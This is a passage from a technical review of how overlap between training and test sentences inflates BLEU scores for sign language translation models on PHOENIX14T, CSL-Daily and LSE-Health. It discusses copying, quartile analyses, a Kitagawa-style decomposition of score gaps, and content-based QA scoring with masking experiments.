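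On PHOENIX14T, about 100 of GFSLT-VLP's 642 outputs (16%) are exact copies of training sentences. Only 31 references occur in the training set, so at least about 70 of the copies differ from their reference. A few of these differences will be harmless, like the other phrase for "at the sea" in the wind sentence.

A shift in the average would be weaker evidence than the copies, because any model that tends towards common wording will produce sentences closer to its training data than people do, even if it has memorised none of them. Short outputs are also more likely to match something by chance, and Alkain and colleagues don't separate short copies from long ones. Their plot of each output's training-likeness against that of its reference is stronger evidence. The copies appear across the range of reference scores, including where the reference resembles nothing in training. If the model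 copied only when the signer used a stock phrase, the references for those copies would all score near 100. TwoStream-SLT's points lie closer to the diagonal, where output and reference are equally training-like.

Artiaga and colleagues give examples of this from models tested on a signer left out of training. GFSLT-VLP got *liebe zuschauer guten abend* ("dear viewers, good evening") exactly right. But it translated a forecast of heavy snow and stormy winds tomorrow as a fluent sentence about pleasant spells, thick clouds, showers and isolated thunderstorms tomorrow. SignCL, another gloss-free model, translated the greeting as a goodbye: have a nice evening and take care.

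Alkain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely less on the video as the sentence goes on. They cite an analysis of a model, trained on a different sign language dataset, that attended to the video at first and then mostly to its own previous words. This is plausible, but even a model that recalls a training sentence needs information from the video to select it. When Ranum and colleagues replaced the visual information with random noise, none of their six systems, including GFSLT-VLP, scored above 1.2 BLEU.

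| | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily | LSE-Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training-likeness of references | 78.2 | 46.7 | 63.5 |
| GFSLT-VLP outputs identical to a training sentence | 16% | very few | over 25% |
| GFSLT-VLP's BLEU score | 20.27 | 10.98 | 4.3 |

GFSLT-VLP copies most on LSE-Health, where it also scores lowest. Alkain and colleagues read these outputs and describe the choice of sentence as almost random. Copying therefore raises BLEU only if the test set contains sentences close to the ones the model copies, as PHOENIX14T does. Alkain and colleagues attribute the copying to LSE-Health's small size and wide subject matter. But PHOENIX14T is about as small, so the subject matter is probably the bigger factor. LSE-Health has about 6,000 different words, compared with PHOENIX14T's 3,000.

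On CSL-Daily, both models rarely produce exact copies. The Chinese script can't explain this, since exact copies are identified the same way in any language. Alkain and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's larger training set and wider range of topics. The training set's size is a doubtful explanation, because the set has almost three recordings of each sentence, which ought to make memorising easier.

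### BLEU from the least to the most training-like sentences

Finally, Alkain and colleagues ranked the test sentences from least to most similar to the training data. They compared the references, not the outputs, with the training data, so a model's copying doesn't affect the ranking. They then calculated BLEU on a growing share of the ranked list until it covered the whole test set.

On PHOENIX14T, GFSLT-VLP scores not much more than 10 on the 70% of test sentences least similar to the training data, and 20.27 on the full test set. Most of the rise comes from adding the most similar 15 to 20% of sentences. On CSL-Daily, the score rises more gradually as more similar sentences are added. On LSE-Health, it stays very low until the most similar quarter, where it starts to rise.

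A cumulative curve can show what a published score depends on, but each point includes all the sentences before it. Measuring how well a model does at each level of similarity requires scoring the sentences at that level separately. Alkain and colleagues divided each test set into quarters, from the least similar to the training data (Q1) to the most similar (Q4).

| Dataset | Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
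|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX14T | GFSLT-VLP | 4.6 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 56.0 |
| PHOENIX14T | TwoStream-SLT | 10.3 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 62.5 |
| CSL-Daily | GFSLT-VLP | 4.0 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 22.2 |
| CSL-Daily | TwoStream-SLT | 15.3 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 38.9 |
| LSE-Health | GFSLT-VLP | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

On PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily, both models' scores rise with each step up in similarity. That alone is not a concern, because training is supposed to make a model better at sentences like those it was trained on. Familiar words and phrases help even when there is no whole sentence to copy. CSL-Daily has hardly any repeated sentences, and its scores still rise steadily.

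PHOENIX14T stands out for its jump in scores from Q3 to Q4, which is 37 points for GFSLT-VLP and 33 for TwoStream-SLT. On CSL-Daily, the increases are 10 and 8 points. Q4 contains PHOENIX14T's stock phrases and near-duplicates, and one would expect a jump this large if the models were reproducing them whole. For comparison, a system that output the nearest training sentence for the wind example would score 51.9.

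Scores in the quarter most similar to the training data (Q4) also understate the difference between the two models. On PHOENIX14T, TwoStream-SLT scores more than twice as high as GFSLT-VLP in the least similar quarter (Q1), but only about an eighth higher in Q4. Glosses seem to help most when there are no similar training sentences to recall.

Some comparisons in the table are much more reliable than others. Each quarter of PHOENIX14T has only about 160 sentences, and Alkain and colleagues give no margins of error. Ranum and colleagues estimated a margin of about 2.3 points either way for GFSLT-VLP on the full test set, and it would be roughly twice as wide for a quarter of the sentences. A difference of 50 points is still reliable, but the differences among the first three quarters of LSE-Health are too small to be meaningful.

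Each test set is divided into its own quarters, so GFSLT-VLP's Q1 scores of 4.6 on PHOENIX14T and 4.0 on CSL-Daily don't show that it is equally poor on unfamiliar German and Chinese signing. Q1 of PHOENIX14T holds the weather forecast sentences least similar to the training set, and some of them may have closer matches in training than much of CSL-Daily does. The quarters also depend on a single character-based measure of similarity. A measure based on words or meaning would move some sentences into other quarters, especially in the middle of the range.

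Sentence length is a more serious problem, because Q4 of PHOENIX14T has the shortest sentences of the four quarters. Short sentences carry less weight in corpus BLEU, so Q4's score of 56.0 raises the total less than it would if the quarters were weighted equally. The plain average of GFSLT-VLP's four scores is 23.0, while its actual score is 20.27. However, short sentences may be easier to translate whether or not they occur in training, and Alkain and colleagues do not adjust for this. When Ranum and colleagues repeated the analysis with length held constant, BLEU still rose most steeply among the sentences most similar to the training data.

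### A baseline that only looks up sentences

The quartile table shows where the models score well, but not how much of that score copying alone would have earned. Alkain and colleagues describe a baseline that could measure this. In text translation, it would find the training source sentence most similar to each test sentence and output the translation stored with it. Its score would come entirely from the overlap between the two sets, and a trained model should do much better. Suppose the baseline scored 18 on PHOENIX14T. A model that scored 20 would then be only slightly better than copying, whereas the same 20 would be respectable if the baseline scored 3.

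Building this for sign language requires finding the training video closest in meaning to a test video. Comparing images directly doesn't work, because two clips of the same presenter in the same jacket look alike whatever they sign, and two people signing the same sentence differ in speed, build and style. Alkain and colleagues tried to build such a system but failed.

A simpler version needs no video. For each test sentence, take the training sentence closest to the *reference*, which the training-likeness calculation has already found, and score it as if it were the output. A real system couldn't do this, because it doesn't have the reference, but the result would give a ceiling on the score a system could get by copying. The ceiling would be rough, since the closest string isn't always the one with the highest BLEU. Alkain and colleagues do not report this figure, although it would have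 taken them only minutes to calculate.

The SignRAG system of Rao and colleagues can search for similar sign videos. It reduces each frame to the positions of 77 points on the body, and an encoder trained on signing and text turns these into one vector per frame. To compare two clips, it measures how similar each frame of the test clip is to the frames of the training clip, then averages the results, giving the closest frames slightly more weight. It then passes the translations of the three best-matching training clips to a language model, along with the test video. On CSL-Daily, this raised BLEU from 29.72 to 31.22. Searching all 18,401 training clips took about a minute for the whole test set. Scoring the translation of the single best match as the output would give Alkain and colleagues the baseline they wanted.

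CSL-Daily has several recordings of each sentence, so a search for clips similar to a training clip tends to return another recording of the same sentence, with exactly the right translation attached. When Rao and colleagues left these matches in during training, the model scored 11.21 on the test set, compared with 31.22 when they removed them. They attribute the difference to the model learning to repeat the retrieved text, which works in training but almost never in testing, since only two of the test sentences occur in the training set. On PHOENIX14T, leaving the matches in would presumably have lowered the score less.

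Even the properly trained version sometimes relies too heavily on what it retrieves. In one case, the signer said that the weather was nice today, but the search returned "The supermarket is closed today", and the model produced a translation about the supermarket holding an event. Further training that rewarded good translations and useful retrieval corrected this error.

### Newer models and the missing experiment

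GFSLT-VLP and TwoStream-SLT date from 2023 and 2022, and newer systems have produced different results. Rao and colleagues collected the published scores below and added their own. All the scores are for systems trained without outside sign language data.

| System | Glosses | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP (2023) | no | 21.44 | 11.00 |
| TwoStream-SLT (2022) | yes | 28.95 | 25.79 |
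| C2RL (2025) | no | 26.75 | 21.61 |
| RVLF (2026) | no | 27.86 | 26.71 |
| SignRAG (2026) | no | 28.63 | 27.73 |

From GFSLT-VLP to SignRAG, the gloss-free score rose by about 7 points on PHOENIX14T and almost 17 on CSL-Daily. The two-to-one gap between the datasets has nearly closed, although neither dataset has changed, so the gap must have depended partly on the models. A weak model gets a large part of its PHOENIX14T score from sentences it can recall, but it can recall almost none in CSL-Daily. A stronger model can also translate sentences it can't recall, which make up nearly all of CSL-Daily. Alkain and colleagues' figures describe two particular models, and the breakdown would have to be repeated before applying them to a 2026 system.

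Their study also does not vary the overlap itself. It compares groups of test sentences, and those in Q4 differ from those in Q1 in more than their similarity to the training data. They are shorter, and they are the most formulaic things a weather presenter says. Measuring how much the repeats affect scores would require removing them from the training set, retraining the model and scoring it on the same test sentences.

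The closest study to this that Alkain and colleagues cite used GPT-4 to add paraphrases of the training translations. BLEU on PHOENIX14T rose modestly, which they attribute to the model depending less on fixed wording. But the original sentences were still in the training set, so the result doesn't show how the model would do without them.

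## Calculating how much of the gap between two datasets overlap explains

One test set can score higher than another because more of its sentences resemble training sentences, or because the model translates its sentences better at every level of similarity. Researchers have to separate these two effects to calculate how much of the gap comes from overlap. The published quartile scores give only a first estimate.

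### A rough estimate from the quartile scores

The numbers below are PHOENIX14T's quartile scores minus CSL-Daily's, in BLEU points, so a positive number means PHOENIX14T scored higher. Alkain and colleagues don't do this subtraction, but their results include the scores needed for it.

| Quarter of the test set | GFSLT-VLP | TwoStream-SLT |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 (least similar to training) | 0.6 | −5.0 |
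| Q2 | 4.8 | −2.5 |
| Q3 | 7.3 | −1.5 |
| Q4 (most similar) | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Sum | 46.5 | 14.6 |

GFSLT-VLP scores higher on PHOENIX14T than on CSL-Daily in every quarter, and 73% of the summed lead comes from Q4. This percentage would not be meaningful for TwoStream-SLT, because three of its four differences are negative. Its unweighted average over the four quarters is 30.7 on PHOENIX14T and 27.1 on CSL-Daily, but over Q1 to Q3 it is 20.1 and 23.1, so its whole lead on PHOENIX14T comes from Q4. The 3-point deficit in the other quarters is less certain, because the quarters are small and BLEU counts words in German but characters in Chinese.

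These figures are rough estimates, because corpus BLEU is not an average of the quarters' scores and the short sentences in Q4 of PHOENIX14T carry less weight. A weighted average of GFSLT-VLP's four scores is close to its real score of 20.27 if Q4 gets a weight of 19% and the other quarters get 27% each. With these weights for both datasets, Q4 still accounts for 65% of the lead, down from 73%.

The quartile boundaries are a bigger problem. Each Q4 holds 25% of its test set by definition, but PHOENIX14T's Q4 contains many repeats and near-duplicates, while CSL-Daily's has hardly any and starts at a much lower similarity. Quartiles therefore hide PHOENIX14T's larger share of training-like sentences, which the calculation should measure. The extra overlap shows up only as a higher Q4 score, which can't be distinguished from the effect of better translation.

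### Splitting the gap with common similarity bins

The remedy is to sort both test sets into the same bins, for example similarity below 60, from 60 to 80, and above 80. Each dataset then has a share of its sentences and a score in each bin.

Evelyn Kitagawa, an American demographer, published the necessary arithmetic in 1955 for comparing death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For translation, similarity bins take the place of age groups and test scores take the place of death rates:

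$$S_A-S_B=\underbrace{\sum_k (p_{kA}-p_{kB})\,\frac{s_{kA}+s_{kB}}{2}}_{\text{shares term}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (s_{kA}-s_{kB})\,\frac{p_{kA}+p_{kB}}{2}}_{\text{scores term}}$$

Here $p_{kA}$ is the share of dataset A's test sentences in bin $k$, and $s_{kA}$ is the average score of those sentences. The shares term is the part of the gap that comes from one dataset having more test sentences that resemble training sentences. The scores term is the part that comes from score differences between the datasets at the same level of similarity to training sentences.

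The numbers in this example are invented. Dataset A repeats itself a lot, and dataset B doesn't.

| Similarity to training | Share in A | Share in B | Score in A | Score in B | Shares term | Scores term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.70 | 5 | 5 | −2.500 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.25 | 15 | 12 | 2.025 | 0.975 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.05 | 50 | 40 | 15.750 | 2.250 |
| Whole test set | 1 | 1 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 15.275 | 3.225 |

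The gap is 18.5 points, of which 15.3, or 83%, come from differences in the shares. The remaining 3.2 points come from the model scoring somewhat higher on A's medium and high bins. Only the total of the shares column has a clear meaning. The low bin's −2.5 is negative only because A has a smaller share of unfamiliar sentences, so they add fewer points to its score.

The split also depends on which dataset's scores are used to weight the difference in shares. Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two datasets' scores. With A's scores alone, the shares term would be 17.25 points, or 93% of the gap, because a highly similar sentence is worth 50 points in A. With B's scores alone, it would be 13.3 points, or 72%. Both are correct: the first is how far A's score would fall if it had B's mix of sentences, and the second is how far B's would rise if it had A's.

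The choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression version of the method to compare the death rates of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to this gap. With men as the reference group, the same differences reduced it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not distinguishable from zero. The paper repeats the analysis on 139 subsets of patients. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, but only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained neural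 network, signs changed in 76 subsets, and 19 of the reversals were significant.

The shares term is unlikely to change sign for translation scores. If dataset A has a larger share of its sentences above every similarity level and scores rise with similarity in both datasets, the term is positive in both directions. Its size can still vary considerably, so it makes sense to report both directions, as Quintero and colleagues advise. In the invented example, overlap accounts for 72 to 93% of the gap, depending on the direction.

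Many papers call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska object to the name because Oaxaca and Blinder's 1973 method uses regression. They show that it is identical to Kitagawa's only for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics. The formula above doesn't need this restriction because it holds for any average score. The regression version is useful when the datasets differ in more than similarity, because it can include other variables, such as sentence length. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies both methods to changes in jobs, notes that their results match closely if the regression has a separate indicator for every bin.

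Kitagawa's version needs only the figures for each group and no data on individuals, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out. This is a practical advantage for sign language research, where the videos show people's faces. If a paper published the share and average score for each bin, other researchers could do the calculation without the videos or the model's outputs.

### Applying the method to real test sets

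The figures published so far aren't enough to apply the formula to PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily. Alkain and colleagues give scores by quartile and plot the similarity of all the test sentences, but they don't give both the share of sentences and the score for the same bins. Anyone with the models' outputs could calculate these in an afternoon, after settling a few questions.

The formula works only if a dataset's score is the average of its sentences' scores, which isn't true of corpus BLEU. The simplest solution is to score each sentence separately with smoothed BLEU and take the mean. The calculation then applies to the gap between the two datasets' means, not the gap between their published scores. Researchers should report both gaps. If the gaps differ a lot, the percentage of one that overlap explains doesn't apply to the other.

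The bins also have to represent the same degree of overlap in both datasets. Chance matches are rarer in Chinese than in German, so uncorrected bins would attribute part of the difference between the scripts to the shares term and inflate the effect of overlap. Binning sentences by how far their overlap scores exceed the random-pair baseline for their language would reduce this problem.

Each bin should be wide enough to hold many sentences from both datasets, but narrow enough that those sentences have similar overlap with the training data. A bin for exact repeats would contain only two CSL-Daily sentences, so their average score would be almost entirely due to chance. A bin for everything above 80 would have enough sentences, but many of those from PHOENIX14T would be exact repeats, compared with hardly any from CSL-Daily. The higher PHOENIX14T score in that bin would then count towards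 the scores term, even though it comes partly from overlap. Repeating the calculation with several sets of bins would show whether the answer depends on the choice of bins.

Even a careful split only divides the gap arithmetically and doesn't show that overlap caused the explained part. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the regression version to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, describes the unexplained part as including the effects of unobserved factors. In machine translation, the explained part needs the same caution, because test sentences that resemble the training data may also be short or easy, and the formula counts the effects of those traits as effects of similarity.

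### Why LSE-Health scores lower than CSL-Daily

Overlap alone does not explain why GFSLT-VLP scores lower on LSE-Health (4.3) than on CSL-Daily (10.98). LSE-Health's test sentences have the higher average training-likeness, at 63.5 compared with 46.7, although some of that difference comes from the script.

In the decomposition, the shares term probably favours LSE-Health, but the scores term outweighs it. The quartile scores alone show that the mix of sentences can't be the main reason for the gap. GFSLT-VLP scores 8.3 on the quarter of LSE-Health most similar to the training sentences, and if it scored that on the whole test set, it would still score lower than it does on CSL-Daily.

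Overlap helps a model only if it can work out from the video which training sentence to recall. When GFSLT-VLP copies a training sentence on LSE-Health, it usually copies the wrong one. The difference between its scores on the quarters of the test set most and least similar to the training sentences gives a rough estimate of how much overlap raises its score.

| | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily | LSE-Health |
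|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP's score on Q4 minus its score on Q1 | 51.4 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| Translated clips per distinct word in the text | about 3 | about 10 | a little over 1 |

If a tenth of the test sentences changed from the kind in Q1 to the kind in Q4, the average score would rise by about 5 points on PHOENIX14T and by 0.6 on LSE-Health. Knowing the amount of overlap is therefore not enough to predict how much it will raise a score.

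The model may learn so little from LSE-Health partly because the dataset has few clips per word. It has about 6,000 different words in 7,738 clips, whereas CSL-Daily has about 2,000 in 20,654. This ratio is crude because common words occur in many clips, but a model trained on LSE-Health must see many words only once or twice. LSE-Health's vocabulary is larger partly because Spanish words, unlike Chinese words, change their endings.

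PHOENIX14T and LSE-Health are a better pair for studying overlap because they are similar in script and size. GFSLT-VLP scores higher on PHOENIX14T than on LSE-Health by 2.1, 9.9, 16.3 and 47.7 points from Q1 to Q4, so Q4 accounts for 63% of the total. The gaps in Q2 and Q3 are also large. The model probably translates ordinary weather sentences better than ordinary health sentences, though the PHOENIX14T sentences in Q2 and Q3 are also closer to their training data than those in LSE-Health.

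Across the three datasets, the correlation between average training-likeness and GFSLT-VLP's score is 0.55. Three datasets are too few to establish statistically whether the two are related, because three pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, more than half the time.

### Predicting scores from the similarity of training and test text

Text translation offers far more combinations of training and test data. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, analysed experiments with mBART, a pretrained multilingual model. Researchers had trained it further to translate English into Kannada, Gujarati, Hindi, Sinhala and Tamil, using either the Bible or government and news text. They then tested it on both kinds of text and on FLORES, a general test set. The scores are in spBLEU,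 which counts pieces of words. These are some of the results for Sinhala:

| Training data | Government test | Bible test | FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 government sentences | 21.7 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 25,000 government sentences | 47.0 | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 Bible sentences | 0.4 | 21.6 | 0.8 |
| 25,000 Bible sentences | 0.9 | 38.5 | 1.9 |

On government text, a thousand government sentences were worth far more than 25,000 Bible verses.

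Khiu and colleagues measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two collections of text. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Parallel Data on Multilingual Language Models for Low-resource Language Translation* (2024) describes the procedure. A program removes very common words such as "the" and calculates the relative frequency of every remaining word in the training text, $P$, and the test text, $Q$. It then compares each with their average, $M$:

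$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when two texts have identical word frequencies and 1 when they have no words in common. If half the words in one text are "rain" and half are "sun", while half the words in the other are "rain" and half are "snow", the divergence is 0.5.

This divergence had a correlation of −0.92 with the translation score, so scores tended to fall as the texts became less alike. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.25 with the score, and six measures of distance between the languages all had correlations close to zero. A straight-line prediction from divergence alone had a typical error of 5.6 points, compared with 13.2 from data size alone. Adding data size and all the language distances to divergence reduced the error only to 4.6.

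The correlation of −0.92 overstates the importance of similarity. Most of the results fall into two groups, high scores for matching text and scores near zero for mismatched text, so any measure that separates the Bible from government documents will correlate strongly with them. Khiu and colleagues found that scores varied widely when divergence was low. When they analysed each combination of training and test text separately, data size predicted the score to within about 2.3 points. The results could also reveal little about the effect of language distance, because all five languages are about equally far from English.

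Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *EnSiTa*, ran a similar but broader test in English, Sinhala and Tamil. Their texts included subtitles, health information, literature, news, mathematics and the Bible. They calculated the correlation between divergence and score only for models tested on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on, so that the difference between matching and mismatched text would not influence the result. The correlation was −0.56 for a model trained from scratch and weaker for pretrained models, presumably because pretrained models had already learned words from many subjects. Sign language models are more like the model trained from scratch, since they usually learn signing from one small dataset.

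Even when training and test text were of the same kind, models scored higher on some kinds than on others. Ranathunga and colleagues compared several possible reasons, including the overlap between training and test sets, and concluded that the amount of text mattered most. Subtitles average 7.7 English words per sentence and Bible verses 25.2, so 5,000 verses contain more than three times as much text as 5,000 subtitles. The number of sentence pairs, which most papers report, can therefore be a misleading measure of training data. Their conclusion is weak evidence against an effect of overlap, because they had checked their new test sets to keep training sentences out.

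More training data doesn't always help. When Ranathunga and colleagues increased the Bible training data for NLLB-600M, a pretrained translation model, from 1,000 to 25,000 verses, its score on a newer version of FLORES fell by 7.2 points. The score is chrF++, which mainly compares short runs of characters. The same increase in subtitle data barely changed the score.

These results don't isolate the effect of repeated sentences, because two sets of weather forecasts would have a low divergence even if they shared no sentences. The results support the broader claim that a narrow subject raises scores, which it would do on PHOENIX14T with or without the repeated sentences.

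### Predicting scores from language and data size

Other studies keep the text the same and change the languages. In *A Cross-Lingual Perspective on Neural Machine Translation Difficulty*, Ploeger, Bjerva and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for each of the 56 translation directions between eight languages. Every model learned from the same 77,941 sentences of European Parliament speeches, in its own language pair. The scores still differed widely. On chrF2, a character-based score, translation into French got 75.8 from Portuguese but 58.2 from Finnish. The best predictors were similarity in word order and the share of word pieces two languages have in common, each with a correlation of 0.63.

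In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested two large pretrained models on 364 language pairs, again with the same sentences throughout. They predicted scores from the source language, the amount of web text in the target language, whether the two languages share a script, how closely they are related, and the target language's vocabulary and word order. These factors explained 40% of the variation in scores for NLLB-200. They explained 71% for Tower+, but only with an extra variable for whether its developers had trained it specifically on the target language, and that variable accounted for most of the explained variation.

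The effect of language distance can also depend on how much training data there is. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found a significant interaction between the two in translations by GPT-4 and Llama 2.

The studies disagree about the best predictor largely because they varied different things. For studies that report correlations, the last column gives the squared correlation.

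| Study | What differed between tests | Best predictor or set of predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khiu and colleagues | subject, data size, target language | similarity of word frequencies | 84% |
| Ranathunga and colleagues, model trained from scratch | subject of training and test text | similarity of word frequencies | 31% |
| Ploeger and colleagues | language pair | word order or shared word pieces | 40% |
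| Hirak and colleagues, NLLB-200 | language pair, amount of text | all factors together | 40% |
| Hirak and colleagues, Tower+ | the same | all factors, plus specific training | 71% |

The similarity between training and test text hardly varied in Ploeger and colleagues' study, and language distance hardly varied in Khiu and colleagues' study, so neither factor could have predicted differences in scores there. PHOENIX14T, CSL-Daily and LSE-Health differ in subject, language, amount of data and overlap, so none of these percentages applies to the gaps between them. The predictions are also too imprecise to use for these gaps. Khiu and colleagues' most accurate formula using all their factors had a typical error of 4.2 points, nearly half of GFSLT-VLP's 9.3-point gap between PHOENIX14T and CSL-Daily.

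## Separating overlap from sentence length, easy text and the choice of metric

Alkain and colleagues sort test sentences into quartiles only by their similarity to the training data, so the quartile scores can't show whether models translate the most similar sentences well by recalling training examples or because those sentences are easy. A short greeting might score well even with a system that had never seen it.

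Researchers can hold sentence length constant, use a score that ignores wording, or compare the model with one that hasn't seen the test sentences. Each approach leaves some other cause uncontrolled, so researchers have to combine evidence from several.

### Holding sentence length constant

Yazdani and colleagues grouped the PHOENIX14T test sentences by length and scored four systems on each group. Scores fell as sentences got longer on every metric, including those that track meaning. However, only 42 of the 642 sentences have six words or fewer, and the 31 references that occur verbatim in training average 5.8 words. Many of the shortest sentences may therefore be repeats of training sentences, in which case overlap explains some of the apparent effect of length.

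Ranum and colleagues estimated the effect of training-likeness among sentences of the same length. They used released copies of six models. Five are gloss-free: GFSLT-VLP, Fla-LLM, CiCo, SignCL and C2RL. The sixth, SingleStream, is a version of TwoStream-SLT that uses only the raw video, and its developers trained it with glosses. For each model, they took all the test sentences within a 12-point range of training-likeness, such as 60 to 72, and fitted a linear regression:

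$$\text{score}_i=\alpha+\beta\,\ell_i+\gamma\,n_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the training-likeness of sentence $i$, $n_i$ is the length of its reference, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't predict. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of points by which the score rises for each extra point of training-likeness when length stays the same. They then moved the range up by two points and repeated the calculation. To compare metrics with different averages, they divided each coefficient by the model's mean sentence score, $\bar C_m$:

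$$S_m(\ell)=\frac{100\,\beta_m(\ell)}{\bar C_m}$$

A sensitivity of 10 means one more point of training-likeness raises the score by 10% of the model's mean. The calculation leaves out exact copies because they all have a training-likeness of 100, so no slope can be fitted to them. Exact copies are also only half as long as the sentences just below 100, so including them would again mix the effect of length with that of similarity.

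On PHOENIX14T, the sensitivity of BLEU-4 was 3.9% over most of the range below 80 and rose to 32% for the most training-like sentences. Since the mean BLEU-4 score was about 22, each point of training-likeness corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 BLEU points over most of the lower range and about 7 for the most training-like sentences. Near the top of the range, two sentences of equal length that differ by three points of training-likeness would differ by about 21 BLEU points on average.

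Part of this acceleration comes from the way BLEU is calculated. If a system gets each word right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the four n-gram precisions are $q$, $q^2$, $q^3$ and $q^4$, and the score is $q^{2.5}$. A small improvement in $q$ adds about 2.6 times as many BLEU points at a score of 50 as at a score of 10. The rise in BLEU would therefore accelerate even if the system never recalled a whole sentence, though by much less than the eightfold rise on PHOENIX14T.

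The regression also adjusts only for length. Two ten-word sentences can still differ in how common their words are and how simple their grammar is, and the one more similar to the training data is probably easier in both respects.

### Scoring the content instead of the wording

If training-like sentences are easier to understand, models should get more of their content right as well as more of their wording. Ranum and colleagues measured content with a question-answering (QA) score. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with public weights, picks out information in the reference, such as places, times and quantities, and writes multiple-choice questions about it. For *es kommen dann ein paar wolkenfelder* ("then a few cloud fields come"), one question is how many cloud fields are coming, with the options "many", "several", "a few", "one", "none" and "not stated". The language model then answers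 the questions using only the system's translation, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

The procedure discards a question if the language model can't answer it from the reference, can answer it without any text, or finds more than one correct option. This leaves about nine questions per sentence for PHOENIX14T and seven for CSL-Daily. Generating a new set of questions typically changes a system's score by a third of a point or less.

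The QA score is much less sensitive to wording than BLEU. Ranum and colleagues tested both on the German news sentences with several equally faithful versions. The score gap between faithful versions and unrelated sentences was 12.5 times the typical variation among the faithful versions for QA and 2.1 times for BLEU.

QA is worse at detecting a reversed meaning. On English sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, it still gave 55.7%, compared with 95.4% for true paraphrases. Changing who did what to whom leaves most other details correct. The score is also slightly too high. A human judge answered 50 questions from sign language systems' translations and agreed with the language model on 46. On the other four, the judge thought the translation didn't contain the answer, but the language model chose one anyway.

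The table gives the sensitivity of both metrics to training-likeness, with length held constant.

| Sentences | BLEU-4 | QA |
|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX14T, training-likeness below 80 | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| PHOENIX14T, most training-like | 32% | 6.5% |
| PHOENIX14T, average over the top quarter of the range | 23.5% | 3.6% |
| CSL-Daily, average over the top quarter of the range | 8.4% | 2.5% |

BLEU was more sensitive to overlap than QA for all six models on both datasets. The difference was largest near the top of the overlap range in PHOENIX14T, as one would expect if the models reproduced familiar sentences nearly word for word. If those sentences were just easier to translate, the two scores should have risen more evenly.

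Overlap affects QA more than Ranum and colleagues suggest when they describe it as barely responding. The mean QA score on PHOENIX14T is about 56, so a sensitivity of 6.5% is 3.6 points for each point of training-likeness, about half the figure for BLEU. Overlap must have some effect on QA, because a model that recalls the right sentence also gets all its information right.

Dividing by the mean also makes QA look steadier than it is. QA averages 79.7 on the 31 verbatim repeats and 57.1 on the other sentences, a 1.4-fold rise, while BLEU rises 2.4-fold, from 21.4 to 52.5. But QA can't go above 100, so it could have risen at most 1.75-fold. QA rose by 53% of the distance to 100, and BLEU by 40%. The scores on the verbatim repeats are weak evidence that QA is robust to overlap. The slopes among near-copies are better evidence, since they also control for length.

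Ranum and colleagues also calculated how much of its full score each metric keeps on the least training-like tenth of the test set.

| Dataset | BLEU-4 | QA |
|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX14T | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| CSL-Daily | 32.1% | 49.8% |

This calculation doesn't adjust for sentence length. The QA score falls by about half on both datasets, so models capture less of the content of unfamiliar sentences even in CSL-Daily, where hardly any sentences repeat. BLEU falls far more on PHOENIX14T, where wording repeats, than on CSL-Daily. Because BLEU measures matching wording, this larger drop is hard to explain by easy text alone.

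### Masking the hands and face

A model needs few visual cues to recall a stock sentence, so Ranum and colleagues covered parts of the signer in every frame of the test videos to see how much of the signing six models use. With both hands masked, GFSLT-VLP, CiCo and SignCL kept 80 to 83% of their BLEU scores on PHOENIX14T. Masking the face lowered scores more, and the six models kept 53 to 68%.

With both the hands and face masked, the five gloss-free models still averaged 7.3 BLEU, almost three times the 2.5-point difference between the best and worst of the six models on the original videos. The models do use the video, since replacing it with noise reduces their scores almost to zero, but a small difference in BLEU is poor evidence that one model translates signing better than another.

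The datasets differ much more in QA scores. The table gives the percentage of the original QA score that each model kept, from the lowest of the six to the highest.

| Change to the video | PHOENIX14T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands masked | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face masked | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Frames in random order | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Visual information replaced with noise | 8–15% | 1–6% |

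Without the hands, the same six model designs lose nearly all the content of CSL-Daily but keep most of the content of PHOENIX14T. Ranum and colleagues suspect PHOENIX14T's narrow subject is the reason. If nearly every sentence is about rain, wind or temperature, a few clues may be enough to reconstruct much of a forecast.

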